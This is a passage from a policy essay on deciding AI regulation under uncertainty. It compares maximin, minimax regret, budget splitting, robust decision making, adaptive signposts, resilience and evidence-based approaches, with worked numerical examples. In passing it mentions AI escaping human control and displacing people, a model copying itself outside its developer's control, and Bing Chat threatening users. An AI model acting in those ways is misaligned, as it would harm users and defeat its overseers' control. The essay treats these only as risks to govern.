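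Economists also object that maximin implies infinite risk aversion, a criticism first made of Rawls. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of posing a serious long-term danger that trials missed. A regulator who followed maximin would have to reject it. Sunstein replies that such examples include probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases where they are unavailable. He concedes that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If the chance of a terrible outcome is certain to lie between 0.02% and 0.05%, it may be foolish to eliminate it whatever the sacrifice.

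Milton Friedman raised a more radical objection, that uncertainty does not exist because every choice implies a probability. Phillips-Robins accepts this and adds that officials cannot avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. Sunstein answers that choices reveal beliefs but do not show that those beliefs have any support. An observer could infer probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may have no idea what the real odds are. This is a fair reply to Friedman, but it does not establish that officials should use maximin instead of their best guess.

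Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually say something about the odds, perhaps that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. He still thinks that exceptions occur, possibly including AI, and that officials facing one should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it.

Neither question requires probabilities, but both require officials to judge roughly how much better or worse one outcome is than another. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should probably allow the technology. If the possible loss were a million lives, a ban would look much more sensible.

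Either K or U could be the better choice under this test. Suppose 100 towns face the same danger. K would save about 40 of them, and U would save between 10 and 90. If the country can shelter the people of at most 70 ruined towns, K's reliability is very valuable, because U might leave 90 towns ruined and many people with nowhere to go. If the country has shelter for everyone, there is less reason to give up the chance of saving 90.

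A government that follows maximin can also spend its whole budget on one threat. Suppose it faces 20 potential catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 serious but lesser dangers, some with a 90% chance of occurring. Preventing a single catastrophe might take all the money, leaving nothing for the harms that are very likely to happen.

An official can give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed averaging the best and worst results, using a chosen weight *w* for the worst. For U this gives 10*w* + 90(1 − *w*), which equals K's 40 when *w* is 0.625. The official funds K if *w* is higher than that and U if it is lower. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) also defends giving worst cases more, but not exclusive, attention. It argues that avoiding risk is a better basis for precaution than ambiguity aversion,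 the preference for known probabilities. Someone who avoids risk worries about bad outcomes even when the odds are known.

### Applying maximin to AI regulation

Tokson argues that when a new technology carries a substantial risk of catastrophe, regulating to reduce the risk is better than waiting until someone can quantify it. He supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. He also holds that experts can roughly estimate the danger by multiplying the chances that AI becomes more capable than people, escapes their control and then displaces them. Such estimates help show that the threat is realistic, but the more officials trust them, the less reason they have to use a rule designed for cases where probabilities are unavailable.

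The strongest reply to Tokson is that restricting AI has worst cases too. Phillips-Robins observes that AI might design cures for the worst diseases or might destroy humanity, and that a precautionary rule cannot establish whether building it or not building it is riskier. Other critics fear that if one country restricts its developers, a less careful rival will be first to build the most powerful systems.

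Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) had anticipated much of this in *Systemic Regulation of AI*. They observe that many of AI's benefits come with harms, as when economic growth puts people out of work, and that regulating AI is different from banning it. They also argue that avoiding extinction can justify giving up enormous gains, because human life is already valuable and people will go on inventing things without superhuman AI. If an asteroid or a lethal pandemic threatened, they add, governments could relax the rules and use AI against it. They also see a moral duty to err on the side of caution, especially as later generations could still choose to speed up.

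The first of these points is weak for medicine, since a cure for cancer need not eliminate anyone's job or invade their privacy. Relaxing the rules in an emergency might come too late if nobody had developed the necessary systems. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that slightly better preparation for unknown threats cannot justify having no regulation. Their best argument is that a society can reverse a delay but not an extinction. However, the deaths of people waiting for a treatment are also irreversible, and a rival's lead might be permanent.

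The objection about lost benefits is therefore much stronger against a long halt than against a duty to test models before release. But a modest rule may also leave the worst case almost as likely as before. To justify such a rule by maximin, its supporters need evidence both that AI is dangerous and that the rule would work.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Precautionary principles differ in what they require. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 statement by scientists, lawyers and activists dropped the reference to cost and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The strictest versions forbid an activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur.

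The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is closer to the Rio version. Companies that sign it recognise the precautionary principle for large-scale risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data. They agree to consider how fast models are improving and spreading when they identify such risks, but under the code their precautions should also be proportionate to the danger.

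Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, derives the weak version from signal detection theory, a method for deciding how much evidence should set off an alarm. A regulator can make two mistakes: blocking a harmless technology (a false alarm) or allowing a harmful one (a miss). To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the regulator should intervene when the evidence is at least *L* times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a harmless one, where

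*L* = (chance it is harmless / chance it is harmful) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, *L* is 9, and the regulator needs strong evidence of harm before intervening. If a miss is 90 times as bad as a false alarm, *L* is 9 × 1/90, or 0.1, and the regulator should intervene unless the evidence favors safety by more than ten to one.

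The quality of the tests matters too. In the table below, test scores follow a bell curve. The average scores of harmful and harmless technologies are two standard deviations apart on the good test and 0.2 standard deviations apart on the poor one.

| | Good test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 90 times as much | Blocks 98% of harmful and 56% of harmless technologies | Blocks practically everything |
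| Equal costs | Blocks 46% of harmful and 2% of harmless technologies | Blocks practically nothing |

With the poor test, hardly any result could change the decision, so the regulator has no reason to wait for one. Kaivanto calls an immediate block a red light and immediate permission a green light. Under an amber light, the regulator waits and monitors because further results could affect the decision. The weak precautionary principle corresponds to the red light, which is the right choice when tests are poor and misses are much worse than false alarms.

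This method still requires probabilities, because the formula includes the chance that the technology is harmful. It also depends on how well the intervention works, because it measures a miss by the loss that intervening would have prevented. If a miss is 90 times as bad as a false alarm when the intervention always succeeds, it is 81 times as bad when the success rate is 90% and 9 times as bad when the rate is 10%. Between those two rates, *L* rises from 0.11 to 1, so the evidence needed to justify acting varies ninefold across Policy U's range.

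Kaivanto thinks regulators can estimate these costs for a specific product, especially in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests it on a small scale under supervision. But general-purpose models have too many possible uses, both legitimate and malicious, for anyone to list the costs of every mistake. A regulator might be confident that missing a dangerous frontier model would be worse than blocking a safe one, but be unable to tell whether it would be nine times worse or 900 times worse.

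## The case for policies that do tolerably well in many futures

An official who funds Policy K because Policy U might avert only 10 units of harm could be making a serious mistake. If U would have averted 90 units, choosing K results in 50 more units of harm. Maximin does not account for this kind of loss. Some economists and policy analysts instead compare each option with the best choice the official could have made, or look for a policy that performs acceptably in most of the futures they can describe. Neither method requires a probability that U will succeed.

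### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) explains that this loss arises because the decision-maker did not know the true situation. Leonard Savage, whose theory Bayesians rely on, also proposed the minimax regret rule, in 1951. Under this rule, the official chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

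For K and U, regret is largest at the two ends of U's range:

- If U's success rate is 10%, K is the better policy. It averts 40 units and U averts 10, so funding U brings a regret of 30.
- If U's success rate is 90%, U is better. It averts 90 units and K averts 40, so funding K brings a regret of 50.

The official should therefore fund U, whose largest regret is 30. Maximin led to K from the same figures.

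When one option's rate is known, as K's is, minimax regret favours the other option if the midpoint of its range is higher. U's midpoint is 50%, so the rule selects U. Treating every rate as equally likely also favoured U, but that result changed when U was described by the number of adoptions needed per success. Minimax regret gives the same answer under either description because the ends of the range stay the same. Its weakness is that it ignores everything except those ends. If experts lowered the top of U's range from 90% to 65%, K's largest regret would fall to 25 and the official would switch to K, even if nobody had thought a rate above 65% likely.

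### Splitting the budget

Manski (2009) argues in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* that officials in this position should often avoid choosing a single policy. He imagines a fatal disease called x-pox that infects a whole community. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, so that everyone lives or everyone dies, or it can give each treatment to half the people and be certain that half will survive. Manski thinks either choice is defensible if everyone falls ill at once. If people fall ill in two waves, the case for splitting is stronger, because the first wave shows which treatment works and the agency can save everyone in the second.

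An official can split K and U in the same way if the policies cover many separate places, such as 100 towns. Let *z* be the share of towns that get U. If U's rate turns out to be 90%, the regret comes from the towns that got K, and is 50 × (1 − *z*). If the rate is 10%, the regret comes from the towns that got U, and is 30 × *z*. Raising *z* reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

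50 × (1 − *z*) = 30 × *z*, which gives *z* = 50/80, or 62.5%.

The largest regret is then 30 × 0.625, or 18.75.

| | Harm averted if U's rate is 10% | Harm averted if U's rate is 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All K | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| All U | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 62.5% U, 37.5% K | 21.25 | 71.25 | 18.75 |

In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), the general formula for the result is the product of the two regrets divided by their sum. Here that is 50 × 30 / 80. The answer is always smaller than either regret, so by this standard a split beats any all-or-nothing choice whenever it is unclear which policy is better.

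A Bayesian who puts U's chance of success at 50% would still fund only U, which averts 50 units on average, compared with 46.25 for the split. An official who chooses the split gives up 3.75 units on average for protection against a large mistake, and whether that is worthwhile is a matter of judgement. But the split also produces evidence, which this comparison leaves out.

To use that evidence, Manski proposes recalculating the split every year. In his example, pupils in a school district complete an average of 2.7 of the four years of high school. With a new summer programme, the average could be anything from zero to four, so the district enrols (4 − 2.7) / 4, or 32.5%, of its pupils. A year later, 90% of them have passed their first year. The programme's average must now be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group rises to 40%. By the fourth year the district knows that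 the programme's average is 3.1 and enrols everyone. No group of pupils has to make a sacrifice for later ones, because each year's split minimises the maximum regret for that year's pupils.

### Which AI measures a government can divide

The calculation assumes that a policy covering half the towns brings half the benefit, and that the benefit stays in those towns. Manski's example of a policy that doesn't meet these assumptions is a limit on carbon emissions. A government could set different limits for different firms, but every firm's emissions affect the same climate, so nobody could tell which limit had worked better. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) names two other obstacles, large fixed costs and moral objections to treating people differently.

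Some AI measures can be divided between two options. A government that wants to protect hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks can install one defence in some hospitals and another in the rest, since each hospital benefits mostly from its own defence. Banks can try two kinds of warning about AI-generated scams on different customers. A research agency can split its grants between two approaches to making models safer, although a discovery from either would benefit everyone.

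Many rules for frontier developers are more like carbon limits. If only half of the developers have to guard their models against theft, thieves can steal from the other half, and the copies can spread anywhere. A buyer turned away by one seller of synthetic genetic material can order from another that does not screen customers. Testing half of all new models would leave everyone exposed to the risks of the untested half. An agency would also have to hire experts and buy computing power before it could test even one model.

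Competing companies would also object if a lottery decided which of them had to follow a rule. Manski replies that democracies already use lotteries for tax audits, jury service and military drafts, which treat people differently but give each the same chance of being chosen. American states also pass different laws and learn from each other's results. This helps less with frontier AI than with schools, because the same model is sold in every state.

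Governments therefore tend to be able to divide measures against common, local harms but not those against catastrophes. When splitting is impossible, the official is left with the all-or-nothing choice of U, and the largest regret is 30 instead of 18.75. A government might still divide its budget between two national measures, but only if each works with partial funding. A half-built security system may not stop anyone, whereas half as many inspectors may still find about half as many violations.

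### Robust decision making

K and U differ in one unknown number, whereas real policies depend on many. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed in 2003 that analysts use computers to examine policies across a vast range of futures. Their method is called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as a cycle:

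1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, list the options and list what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each option through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions under which each option fails.
4. The participants revise the options to deal with those conditions, consider whether the changes are worth the cost, and run the new versions.

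The usual procedure is to agree on a forecast and then work out the best policy for it. People who disagree about the forecast can get stuck at the first step. With robust decision making, they can instead start from a proposed policy and may find that it works under each of their forecasts.

In 2007 RAND used the method to help a water agency in southern California whose 25-year plan did not account for climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 futures, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than expected. Costs were that high only when three conditions occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, noticeably less rain reached the underground reserves, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The agency then considered having managers check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take further action if it grew too large. This cut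 the number of expensive futures to about 30. The agency chose a version of the plan that also expanded water recycling and storage early on, which reduced the number to 25.

Another case involved the American law on terrorism insurance, under which the government covers part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress wanted to know whether renewing the law would save taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. Two government agencies had concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. Under almost any other assumption about those payments, the law saved money, and Congress renewed it.

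These are RAND's accounts of its own work, and the improvements in the water plan occurred only in a model. But the insurance case does show an advantage. Nobody could forecast what a future Congress would do, and the analysts did not need to, because they could show that their conclusion held for nearly anything it might do.

### What an analysis of an AI rule would involve

Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for an AI safety rule. The closest work is less formal. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and argues that this is hard to do for many proposals. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, from a slump in AI to an explosive acceleration, against which governments can test their policies. Drescher (2026), in *Tactical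 and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, outlines a think tank or software that would run computer models for this purpose, but leaves it to others to create.

A very small example with invented figures shows what such an analysis could reveal. The rule discussed earlier costs $100 million and targets a harm of $10 billion. The chance of the harm is 1%, 2%, 5% or 8%, and the rule's success rate is 10%, 30%, 60% or 90%, which makes 16 possible futures. A lighter version of the rule costs $20 million and is half as effective.

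| | Full rule | Lighter rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures in which benefits exceed costs | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 | not applicable |
| Largest regret | $90 million | $280 million | $620 million |

The full rule fails in every future where the chance of the harm is only 1% or the rule's success rate is only 10%. It also fails in one other future, where the chance of the harm is 2% and the success rate is 30%. A legislature could respond by looking for a cheaper version, or by adopting the full rule only if the danger grows.

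The two rows of results favor different choices, because the lighter rule is worth its cost in more futures but the full rule has the smaller maximum regret. Analysts who use robust decision making often count the futures in which an option meets some standard, and the standard they choose can change which option they favor. An official who wants to avert at least 30 units whatever happens will choose K. One who wants to stay within 20 units of the best choice will prefer U, which does so across 87.5% of U's range, compared with 62.5% for K. The split between them stays within 20 units across the whole range.

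A serious analysis would need a much better model than this one. The water agency's analysts could draw on knowledge of rainfall and underground reserves, but there is no similar model of how developers, criminals and foreign governments would respond to an AI rule. Lempert and colleagues would answer that a model does not have to predict accurately, since analysts use it to work out what follows from each set of assumptions. That is enough to find a breakeven point, as in the example, but an analyst who leaves out an important response will not discover that the policy is vulnerable to it.

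### Signposts that trigger a change

Making the water plan adaptive improved it more than any other change. An adaptive policy lists trends or events for officials to monitor, called signposts, and sets out in advance what they will do if a signpost passes a chosen level. In the small example, if the full rule works 60% of the time, it becomes better than the lighter rule once the chance of the harm exceeds about 2.7%. A legislature could pass the lighter rule now and include a provision that the full rule takes effect when the chance of the harm reaches that level.

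Officials cannot observe a probability directly, so they need an observable signpost. One candidate, from the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity panel, is whether AI enables non-experts to make influenza virus. Researchers can test how much a model helps people with such work.

Few AI laws have signposts like this. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compared how four prominent American, Chinese and European frameworks can change. The European Union, for example, can amend parts of its AI Act without passing a new law, but it is unclear what information would lead it to add a type of system to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues consider this only partly a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to miss some, and open-ended standards leave regulators free to respond. But that freedom also lets regulators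 put off a decision indefinitely.

Developers have gone further than legislators. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear triggers that require the company to add safeguards or hold a model back when it reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. But these triggers apply only to a company's own models and are set separately for each hazard. They do not cover a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, or a model that copies itself outside the company's control without becoming more capable. Anthropic also has an external signpost, but one that can reduce protection. Mengesha points out that the company allows for lowering its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them.

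Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plan were met. Mengesha supports the idea with experiments in which people contribute money to avert a shared disaster. When the players do not know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate, because nobody expects the others to pay. Publishing the plans would address the doubt about what others will do, but it would not show where the danger begins.

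Signposts are useful only if there is time to act on them. The water agency planned to check its figures every five years, whereas forecasts of AI progress have changed sharply in less than three months. Setting the trigger at the right level is also a problem. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed.

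Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from safety tests. They compare AI with an epidemic, where the harm from delay multiplies while the burden of acting early rises only steadily. If a harm doubles every week, a three-week wait for better data makes it eight times as large. This is a good reason to set early triggers for regulatory action when a harm spreads from system to system, as a flaw in widely used trading software might. The argument does not apply to harms that stay the same size while regulators study them.

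### Resilience

Governments can also do tolerably well in many futures by making disasters less damaging. A hospital that can treat patients with its computers switched off will lose less in a cyberattack, whether or not the attackers used AI and whether or not any rule for developers works. A government can therefore value this kind of resilience without knowing exactly how likely an attack is or how often its other policies succeed.

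In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor centre their approach to AI policy on resilience. They prefer it to restricting who can build or obtain powerful models, partly because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree to strengthen society's defences. They also argue that such restrictions can make society more fragile by leaving it dependent on a few companies.

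Mengesha reaches a similar conclusion by considering the limits of prevention. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts to cause some harm, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Most AI safety work still focuses on prevention. Mengesha attributes this to incentives, since a company that slows down or keeps emergency staff on standby bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit.

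But resilience cannot replace prevention for the worst outcomes, because recovery from extinction is impossible. Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the better investment against that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience is easier to defend if, as they believe, AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Someone who thinks one badly controlled system could cause an irreversible catastrophe has less reason to rely on recovery, so a government dividing its money between resilience and prevention still faces this disagreement about AI.

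### Objections

Decision theorists have long objected that regret depends on which options are being compared. Suppose Policy U restricts models that companies run on their own servers. It prevents 90 units of harm if attackers use those models, and 10 if they use models that anyone can download. Someone then proposes Policy V, which targets downloadable models.

| | Harm averted if attackers use downloadable models | Harm averted if they use company-run models | Largest regret without V | Largest regret with V |
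|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| U | 10 | 90 | 30 | 65 |
| V | 75 | 0 | not applicable | 90 |

V has the largest regret, so the official will not fund it. But adding V to the list changes the official's choice from U to K, although nothing about U or K has changed. A lobbyist who wanted to stop U could propose V for this reason alone.

Defenders can reply that V is relevant to the choice. Once V is possible, an official who funds U and turns out to be wrong has missed the chance to avert 75 units, not just 40. And if the official can split the budget, giving about 58% to U, 42% to V and nothing to K produces the smallest possible regret. This reply works only if V is a realistic policy, so officials who use minimax regret should decide which options are feasible, and publish the list, before anyone calculates the regrets.

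Critics also suspect that choosing which futures to consider brings probabilities back in. Leaving a future out treats it as impossible, and counting the futures in which a policy succeeds gives each one equal weight. In the example of the full and lighter rules, an analyst who left out a 5% or 8% chance of harm as too far-fetched would find that the largest regret was $15 million for the lighter rule and $90 million for the full rule. The recommendation would then change to the lighter rule because of a judgement about likelihood that the analyst never expressed as a number.

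Manski accepts that the list of futures is subjective but denies that it is arbitrary, because it should contain everything that the data and well-supported theories do not rule out. People can also agree more easily on what is possible than on how likely it is. For AI catastrophes, however, the evidence rules out very little, and the most extreme futures on the list largely determine the result. The terrorism insurance study offers a better defence. Its analysts showed which assumptions made the law worthwhile, rather than relying on a count, and let members of Congress apply their own beliefs. As in breakeven analysis, the decision still depends on probabilities, but nobody has to agree on an exact figure.

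Finally, a search for robust policies may favour weak ones. Like the lighter rule, a mild measure seldom does much damage, so it counts as tolerable in most futures even if it seldom does much good. Such policies are popular in AI governance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes 23 "low-regret" ideas from the think tank IFP for dealing with the automation of AI research. The research organisation LawAI argues in its essay *Radical Optionality* that governments should aggressively adopt policies that make AI meaningfully safer without significantly hindering innovation. Such policies are worth having if they exist, but we cannot conclude that they will be enough just because they do little harm.

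Regret in the strict sense includes harm that a stronger policy would have prevented, so a measure can be cheap and harmless and still have high regret. The full rule had lower regret than the lighter one, and U had lower regret than K. The bias towards weak measures comes from judging policies by the number of futures in which they break even, and from leaving stronger policies off the list of options.

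## The case for evidence before regulation, and the reply to it

A government that doesn't know whether Policy U works better than Policy K can postpone the choice until someone finds out. In AI policy, people who lean toward waiting usually call for "evidence-based" rules. Most accept some regulation, but they hold that the more a rule costs and the harder it is to repeal, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

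### Reasons to ask for evidence first

This view became prominent in the dispute over SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models that Tokson supported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Five days earlier, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) had argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks before they adopt "highly committal" policy, because major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good.

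One reason to require evidence first is that officials owe an explanation to the people a rule burdens. A developer that has to withhold a model loses revenue, and its customers lose a product they may rely on. If officials cite a measured harm, the developer can dispute the measurement in public or in court, but it has no comparable way to dispute a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor demanded this kind of justification for extinction forecasts, and the same demand applies to any rule that imposes such losses.

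Evidence can also show that a rule would achieve little. Bommasani and his co-authors want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 12 could do so with an AI model. Even a rule that stopped every misuse of the model would only reduce the number from 12 to 10, or by 17%, because those 10 could still use a search engine.

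Early rules may also be hard to undo. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, uses the early internet to show that initial design and governance choices can shape a technology for decades. Rules that apply only to models trained with computing power above a set threshold could have this effect. Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence for the thresholds chosen by the United States and the European Union. Yet changing a threshold is expensive once companies have hired staff and planned products around it. The same reasoning can favour early action, since a period without rules also establishes habits that are hard to change. The report recommends assessing risks early for this reason, and it counts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm.

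Bommasani and colleagues propose four milestones:

1. A classification of the ways AI could cause harm.
2. Research on the marginal risk of each.
3. A classification of possible policies.
4. A blueprint that matches policies to conditions, such as a model gaining a particular ability or causing a particular harm.

The blueprint is the most useful of these because it resembles the signposts of an adaptive policy. People who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks more common could still agree on what to do if it does.

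Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. A public database of AI risks arguably satisfied the first one before Bommasani and colleagues proposed it. So an opponent of a bill could always claim that the groundwork was unfinished. The milestones also don't require anyone to measure how well a policy works, so a government could reach all four and still not know U's success rate.

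### Paying for harm instead of preventing it

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, doubts that more study would be enough. Conventional risk management assumes that engineers can list what might go wrong and install controls against it. This works for software that does exactly what its programmers specified. But generative AI produces endlessly varied output, and people use it in workplaces and markets that nobody fully understands, so it will cause some harms that no procedure can prevent because nobody has thought of them. Howell concludes that society will have to accept some harm while it learns.

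Howell therefore prefers rules for specific uses, together with ways of compensating people after they are harmed, including insurance. A rule for AI that reads medical scans can draw on what doctors know about missed tumours, whereas a rule for a general-purpose model has to cover everything from homework to chemistry. Compensation also requires less foresight, because a court awarding damages has to establish what happened and who was responsible, but not how likely the accident was.

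This approach works best for harms that are small enough to compensate. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Insurance could cover more, but insurers struggle to price events that have never happened, just as they struggle to price terrorism. Nobody could collect compensation after human extinction. Howell's premise also applies poorly to dangers that experts have already named, such as an AI-assisted epidemic.

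### What waiting is worth

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose researchers could measure U's success rate exactly before the government had to choose, and every rate from 10% to 90% is equally likely. Without the study, the government would fund U and avert 50 units of harm on average. With it, the government would switch to K whenever U's rate turned out to be below 40%. The chance of this is 37.5%, and U's average rate in those cases is 25%, so switching would avert 15 more units:

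0.375 × 15 ≈ 5.6 units.

The expected harm averted rises from 50 to about 55.6, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 5.6 units. If the chosen policy would have prevented harm evenly over ten years, and the government does nothing in the meantime, each year of waiting loses about a tenth of 55.6. The government can then wait about one year before the loss exceeds the gain. If AI changes so quickly that the policy will be useful for only two years, the limit is about ten weeks.

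Real studies rarely give an exact answer, and weaker evidence is worth less. Learning the result of one trial of U in another country, as in the earlier example, is worth only 0.3 units on average, because a success would not change the government's choice and after a failure K is only slightly better than U. Ten independent trials would be worth about 4.3 units, most of the value of knowing the exact rate, but there will seldom be ten trials of a measure against rare catastrophes.

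The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls the benefit of information gained through delay "quasi-option value". It exists when a decision is irreversible (it commits resources or creates costs that nobody can recover) and further information is expected. If waiting would never resolve the ignorance, there is nothing to gain from delay.

The irreversibility condition matters a great deal for K and U. Suppose the government can change policies freely and the study takes one year of the ten. The government can fund U during that year, then keep U or switch to K once it knows the result. This averts about 55 units on average, compared with 50 if it leaves the danger unaddressed during the study. A law that expires unless legislators renew it is one way to get this advantage. The argument for doing nothing during the study therefore depends on the claim that early rules are hard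 to undo. Waiting can also be irreversible, because if a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download during the study, no later rule can recall the copies.

### American guidance on deferring a rule

Circular A-4 sets out how US federal agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. The 2003 version, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, lets an agency that lacks data consider deferring its decision "as an explicit regulatory alternative" while it studies the problem further. The circular also warns, "Delaying a decision will also have costs".

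This wording is in force again after a short interruption. The office published a revised version in November 2023, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes. A draft of that revision advised agencies to calculate the value of keeping their options open mainly when irreversibility was important, as with an endangered species. CGO's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* criticised this as too narrow, because deferral is always an option alongside regulating now and never regulating. In January 2025 President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) confirms the return to the older version.

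The guidance on delay is sensible but difficult to follow. An agency considers delay because it lacks information about a rule's effects, but it needs some idea of those effects to calculate the loss from waiting. The figure of 5.6 units could be calculated only because the example gave a range of success rates and treated them all as equally likely. Trump's order also gives agencies a reason to delay that is unrelated to evidence, because an agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal. Rules on national security and some other subjects are exempt. Neither the circular nor the order binds Congress or the states.

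### How a demand for evidence can mislead

Casper and his co-authors argue that demanding strong evidence before acting leads governments to neglect some dangers, because the available evidence is biased. Part of the bias comes from companies. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI.

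Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily check whether a language model insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is harder to detect. Harms without precedent have no record to study. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. But they were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 7% chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights in a row 52% of the time.

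A recent dispute over air pollution shows how a high standard of certainty can affect cost-benefit comparisons. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of some pollution limits, saying the figures had implied more certainty than was justified. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), critics accused the agency of valuing human life at zero. The agency still estimates how much pollution its rules prevent, and the Clean Air Act does not make those rules depend on a cost-benefit comparison. An AI rule without such a law behind it would be more vulnerable, because opponents could weigh a precise dollar cost against a benefit that had no number.

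Casper and colleagues add that industries threatened with regulation have often demanded more evidence to delay it. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of delay and later regretted it. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

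These precedents support early AI rules less than they first appear to. A year before the doctor's testimony, the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed, whereas much of the evidence about AI catastrophes has yet to be gathered. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real, and a list of false alarms would suggest the opposite lesson. Their example of the ozone layer is more relevant because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted others to look.

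They also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had ties to AI businesses that the article did not list. A later notice acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers have good reason to want such ties disclosed, but the ties do not refute the article's argument.

### Rules that produce evidence

If the evidence is poor, Casper and colleagues conclude, the first task of regulation should be to improve it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner. They propose 15 goals, all of the second kind:

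| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institution | Create a government institute to study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Documentation by developers | Register frontier systems; describe their scale and intended behaviour; assess their risks internally; have an outside party assess them; plan how to reduce the risks; monitor use after release; describe security measures; report computing resources; document shutdown procedures |
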